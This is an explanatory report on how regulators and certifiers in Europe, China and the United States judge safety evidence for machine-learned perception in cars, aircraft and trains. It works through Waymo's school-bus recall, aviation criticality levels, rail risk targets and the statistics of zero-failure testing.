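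Long records can hide recent problems too. Suppose a detector misses 100 pedestrians in its first 10,000 encounters, and then a scratched camera lens doubles its miss rate to 2%. After another 1,000 encounters, the miss rate over the whole record is still only 1.09%. CUBICS has this weakness because it gives old and new observations equal weight, so developers should also calculate the miss rate for recent encounters alone.

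Monitoring cannot justify the first release, because most of its evidence arrives only after the cars are on the road. A shadow deployment can provide some of that evidence earlier.

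## How regulators and certifiers decide

Before a car, aircraft or train with a learned perception component enters service, someone has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. In Europe, a public authority decides for all three. The United States also approves aircraft in advance, but it lets car manufacturers certify their own products and investigates if something goes wrong. Authorities also differ in how much they rely on test results and how much on audits of the developer's processes and safety argument.

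### Type approval for cars

Under type approval, a manufacturer submits a new type of vehicle to a national authority and may sell it only after the authority approves it. Countries that apply the same rules under a 1958 UN agreement accept each other's approvals. Many of the older rules rely on fixed tests. The rule on automatic emergency braking, for instance, prescribes track tests with set speeds and a standard dummy.

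In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two texts with a shared technical foundation. One is binding on the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the EU members, Japan and South Korea. The other is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to turn it into law. Both cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, even if a driver has to take over on request, but not driver assistance such as lane keeping.

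The binding text, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July 2026. It will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They need a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, and a safety case supported by evidence from tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as the "center of gravity" of the draft template. It adds that authorities would judge whether a simulator is suitable and could demand audits or further tests. ISO's new simulation standard also addresses whether a simulator is suitable.

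Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that wrote the drafts, told the forum in March 2026 that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A manufacturer therefore has to propose and justify figures such as a minimum detection rate for pedestrians.

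Showing that a system is as safe as a careful driver also takes more test miles than showing that it is as safe as the average driver. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death would only match the American average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. If competent and careful drivers have half the average death rate, the distance doubles to 550 million miles.

The 2022 text of the EU's type-approval rule for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, gives an indicative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1,000 cars driving day and night for more than three years. Manufacturers can hardly do that before they have permission to sell the cars, so the authority has to judge an argument built from smaller pieces of evidence.

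Regulators and certifiers have good reason not to rely on one fixed test, since a car can do well on a published test and fail a slightly different one, as the Honda did when the dummy wore reflective strips. But without fixed tests, the decision depends heavily on the assessors. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, the two reviewers found largely different flaws in the same safety arguments.

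Mutual recognition makes the first assessment especially important. In January 2026, Switzerland's representative asked whether a provision on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities receiving an approval from abroad. The British representative said it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A country may therefore have to accept a car whose safety case its own experts have never assessed.

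Countries are still discussing how to handle retrained models. In October 2026, the Netherlands submitted a paper that proposed avoiding both test procedures for particular AI products and new approvals for model updates, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities could hardly examine every update in detail, but under this scheme they would depend on the manufacturer's own tests to show that a retrained detector is still safe.

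### China's mandatory standard

China published its mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on the same day the UN sent out its draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the standard applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types, including existing models, from 1 July 2028. It covers cars, buses and lorries that drive themselves under certain conditions, with or without a driver ready to take over. One requirement is that if a driver fails to respond to a request to take over, the system must bring the vehicle to a state of minimal risk and be able to change lanes to do so.

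At the January 2026 session, China's representative said the national rules follow the draft UN template but add more detailed provisions. Detailed rules make it easier for manufacturers to know what will pass and for different assessors to reach the same verdict. They also make developers more likely to concentrate on the situations the rules describe.

### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

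American car manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. As of May 2026, none of these standards specifically addressed the safety of automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech. A company therefore doesn't need federal approval of its perception tests before it puts a driverless car on the road, though it may need state permits.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, steps in when there are signs of a defect. It can demand documents, and a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall. For software, a recall can just be an update sent to the cars. States can also act on their own. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

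### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped. The law does not specify an acceptable failure rate, so Waymo's engineers had to derive their own if they wanted one to test against.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive on too early when stopping for school buses, while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The cars already had a function that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a car stopping for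 a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then drove on.

A test of the detector alone would probably have missed this fault, because the cars recognised the bus and began to yield. A driving test that ended as soon as the car stopped would probably have missed it too. In SMIRK's tests, a scenario similarly counted as passed once the car began to brake. To catch the fault, testers would have had to keep each scenario running until the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo's report does not describe the tests that the August release had passed.

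Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what the report calls "successful validation". The report gives no details of this validation either.

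NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October after a media report about a car that had driven around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. The agency put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week and judged it very likely, given that mileage, that there had been similar incidents before. The correction reached the last car eight weeks after the first known case. At that weekly rate, the fleet would have driven roughly 16 million miles in that time.

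Waymo and the school districts counted violations differently. Waymo's report included only citations it linked to the fault, 12 in all, dated between 25 September and 14 November. The districts counted every illegal pass they knew of, whatever its cause. Austin ISD in Texas counted 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Atlanta's public schools recorded another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

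Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but the district recorded five more violations after the letter. On 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that Waymo disagreed. The five violations showed that Waymo had been too optimistic in its letter, but they did not prove that the correction had failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

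NHTSA's director of defect investigations, Tanya Topka, then asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Every affected car had received the update more than three weeks earlier, so the recall required no further work.

The district also lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses of different makes for tests with two cars. These tests could reveal a problem with one make of bus, but they could not show that violations had become rare. Even 100 independent passes without a violation would rule out only violation rates above 3%. A quiet car park may also lack the traffic that led the cars' software to classify them as blocking someone.

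On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus for a different reason, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car correctly stopped for a bus on the other side of the road and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

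The November correction stopped cars from setting off to get out of a bus's way, but it could not prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. Where a car relies on assistants to interpret a scene, testers need to measure the error rate of the car and the assistants together. If a car asks for help at one school bus in ten and assistants answer wrongly one time in 100, the car will illegally pass one bus in 1,000, even if its own software never makes a mistake.

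Five other vehicles passed the same bus in January. Before it decided on the recall, Waymo's safety board had considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison helps estimate the added risk, but it would not be enough under the new UN rules, because drivers who pass a stopped school bus are not competent and careful.

NHTSA had meanwhile asked for much of what an approval authority would expect in a safety case. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the recall, it demanded:

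- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus
- every relevant test or analysis, with the measures and criteria used and the results
- every relevant design change since March 2020
- Waymo's method for detecting and classifying stopped school buses
- the rules by which the car or a remote assistant decides that it may drive on

A count of violations can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of encounters, but NHTSA requested that number only after the cars had been driving past school buses for months.

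On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the correction. It will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. For example, 12 incidents in the eight weeks before it and 20 in the next 30 weeks of school would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. But Waymo had promised to correct the behaviour, not just make it less frequent, and January's incident showed that it could happen in at least one other way.

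Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, since the incidents after the fix may have happened before March. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence than a count of violations, because a car is cited only if someone notices the violation and reports it.

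The NTSB is still investigating. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. On 20 November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, concerning closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

### Criticality levels in aviation

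The European agency EASA and the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approve aircraft and their equipment before use. How much evidence they require depends on what would happen if the equipment failed. Engineers classify the worst effect of a failure, and the classification determines how rigorously they have to develop the software. The usual figures for large aircraft are:

| Severity of the failure | Development level | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
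|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

For conventional software, certifiers rely on evidence that the developers followed a strict process, rather than expecting them to demonstrate these rates by testing. The process becomes more demanding at higher levels. Much of it does not work for a trained network, so SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE have been jointly writing a new standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019.

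In August 2025, the committee presented its seventh draft to the FAA. According to the slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition would cover machine learning only up to level C, or the corresponding levels for air traffic control systems on the ground. Developers must still analyse the hazards of the whole system, and they cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. Pai's warning system for No Entry signs would qualify because losing the warning counts as minor, but a landing system whose failure could destroy the aircraft would not.

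The draft also allows only supervised learning, in which the network learns from labelled examples, and prohibits the network from continuing to learn in service. It treats the model and the data processing it needs as a single unit for assurance, so developers have to verify the prepared inputs as well as the network's weights.

The slides describe safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, with some errors accepted. They also describe a deployed model as either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". A model that meets its thresholds can therefore be "correct" and still make mistakes. How much this label proves depends on how good the requirement is. For example, the airport network could meet its recall requirement even though it never detected faded signs.

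At the time of the presentation, the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The standard did not appear then, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples of how to apply it are due in June 2027, a year later than planned. Applicants and certifiers may therefore have to interpret the standard without them for about the first six months.

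### What EASA and the FAA ask for

EASA describes its "learning assurance" objectives in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024. Applicants should define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the data are complete and representative. They should also test the trained model against its requirements, check that it remains stable when inputs change slightly, and examine its behaviour in adverse conditions. After installing the model on the aircraft's computer, they have to verify it again.

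EASA also expects a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data. For the small collision-avoidance networks that Christensen and colleagues checked input by input, the result is already complete for the rounded inputs. For a camera, applicants have to estimate the bound statistically, and the choice of method matters. A widely used formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives with 95% confidence

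true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

where n is the number of independent test images. For 10,000 images without an error, the bound is 1.2%. The zero-failure formula gives 0.03% for the same result, 40 times lower. Both bounds are valid, but Hoeffding's inequality is designed for any measured error rate and is far from tight when the rate is close to zero. An assessor therefore needs to know which formula the applicant used as well as the final number.

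The concept paper is guidance and is not legally binding. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, including assurance and human factors. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls for introducing AI step by step, starting with less critical uses, and relying on industry standards where possible. It distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, because the latter can change after approval. Until there is an accepted standard, applicants must agree with the FAA for each project on how to show that a learned component is safe.

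The Swiss company Daedalean and the American manufacturer Avidyne have sought approval for PilotEye, which uses cameras and neural networks to find other aircraft and show them to the pilot. They planned to obtain FAA approval while EASA examined the system.

Such a system is a sensible place to start because the pilot is still supposed to look out of the window, and a miss does not itself steer the aircraft into danger. The argument is weaker if pilots come to trust the display and look out less. Testing the networks cannot show whether they do, so the applicant also needs evidence about how pilots use the system.

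### Why rail targets diverge

In the EU, the railway agency or a national safety authority authorises new trains. A company proposing a significant change must also assess the risks of that change, and an independent body checks the assessment. Under European law, the company can show that a risk is acceptable in three ways: by following an established code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly.

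There is no established code of practice for learned obstacle detection, so developers have to use the other two methods, which lead to very different targets. If they compare the system with a human driver, the target depends on how well drivers detect obstacles, which researchers are still trying to measure. If they estimate the risk explicitly, they can use the EU's design targets for technical systems. These are 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour if a failure could directly cause an accident that kills many people, and 10⁻⁷ if it would typically affect very few.

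The miss rate of 1% per obstacle that safe.trAIn considers appropriate looks much more lenient. But the figures have different units, and to compare them we need to know how often a train encounters an obstacle. Suppose this happens once in 10,000 operating hours, and every miss leads to an accident:

| Target | Permitted misses per obstacle | Misses per operating hour | Obstacles to detect without a miss, at 95% confidence |
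|---|---|---|---|
| safe.trAIn | 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 299 |
| EU target for accidents that affect few people | 0.1% | 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 |
| EU target for accidents that could kill many | 0.001% | 10⁻⁹ | About 300,000 |

The targets still differ by a factor of up to 1,000. If obstacles were ten times rarer, the 1% target would match the less strict EU target. A target set for a quiet, fenced line may therefore be far too lenient for a line with many level crossings.

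Engineers can also disagree about what counts as a failure. The EU targets concern technical systems that stop working as intended, but a detector that misses a person in fog may have no fault. Not every miss causes an accident, either. At 160 km/h, a train that brakes at 0.9 m/s² needs about 1.1 km to stop, so it will often hit an obstacle even when the driver or detector has seen it. An engineer who assumes that most misses make no difference will accept a higher miss rate than one who counts every miss as an accident.

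Some of the difference also comes from how much of the system each target covers. The 1% applies to the learned component alone, while a target per operating hour may apply to the whole system. Developers can use a lenient target for one component if they show that the others reduce the risk enough.

### How the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act treats an AI safety component as high-risk if it belongs to a product that needs an independent assessment under certain EU laws. Duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. An amendment has postponed these duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as safety components for managing road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 for components of regulated products.

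Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains on either date, because the Act leaves such products to their own safety laws. However, when the European Commission writes new technical rules under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA's 2025 proposal is an early example of how this could work in aviation.

A company that makes pedestrian detectors for cars will therefore probably encounter the Act's requirements in future type-approval rules. Those rules would still need to specify how to test a detector, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number.

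### What the same test result buys

Suppose a developer has tested a detector on 299 independent and realistic encounters and it has missed nothing. This supports a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The value of the result to an applicant depends on who has to accept it:

| Product | Who decides | What the result buys |
|---|---|---|
| Car under UN or EU rules | An approval authority, before sale | One piece of evidence for the safety case; the authority can ask for more |
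| Car in China | The authorities, before sale | Support for the developer's case, but the car must also meet the detailed national standard |
| Car in the United States | The manufacturer before sale; NHTSA if there are signs of a defect | No federal approval, but a record that NHTSA can demand later |
| Aircraft | EASA or the FAA, before use | Support for a performance requirement, alongside evidence about data, training and development |
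| Train in the EU | A railway authority, before use, with an independent assessment | Enough evidence for a 1% target, if the assessor accepts both the target and the test |

The result is most useful to the train developer, because the target is a number that the test can reach. It is less useful to an aircraft developer whose system is too critical for ED-324, because a perfect score would not bring it within the standard's limits.

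Advance approval lets an authority reject weak evidence before anyone is at risk, but it might not have prevented Waymo's school-bus violations. The fault arose from an update to cars already in service, and unless authorities review such updates, they still depend on the manufacturer to run the right test.
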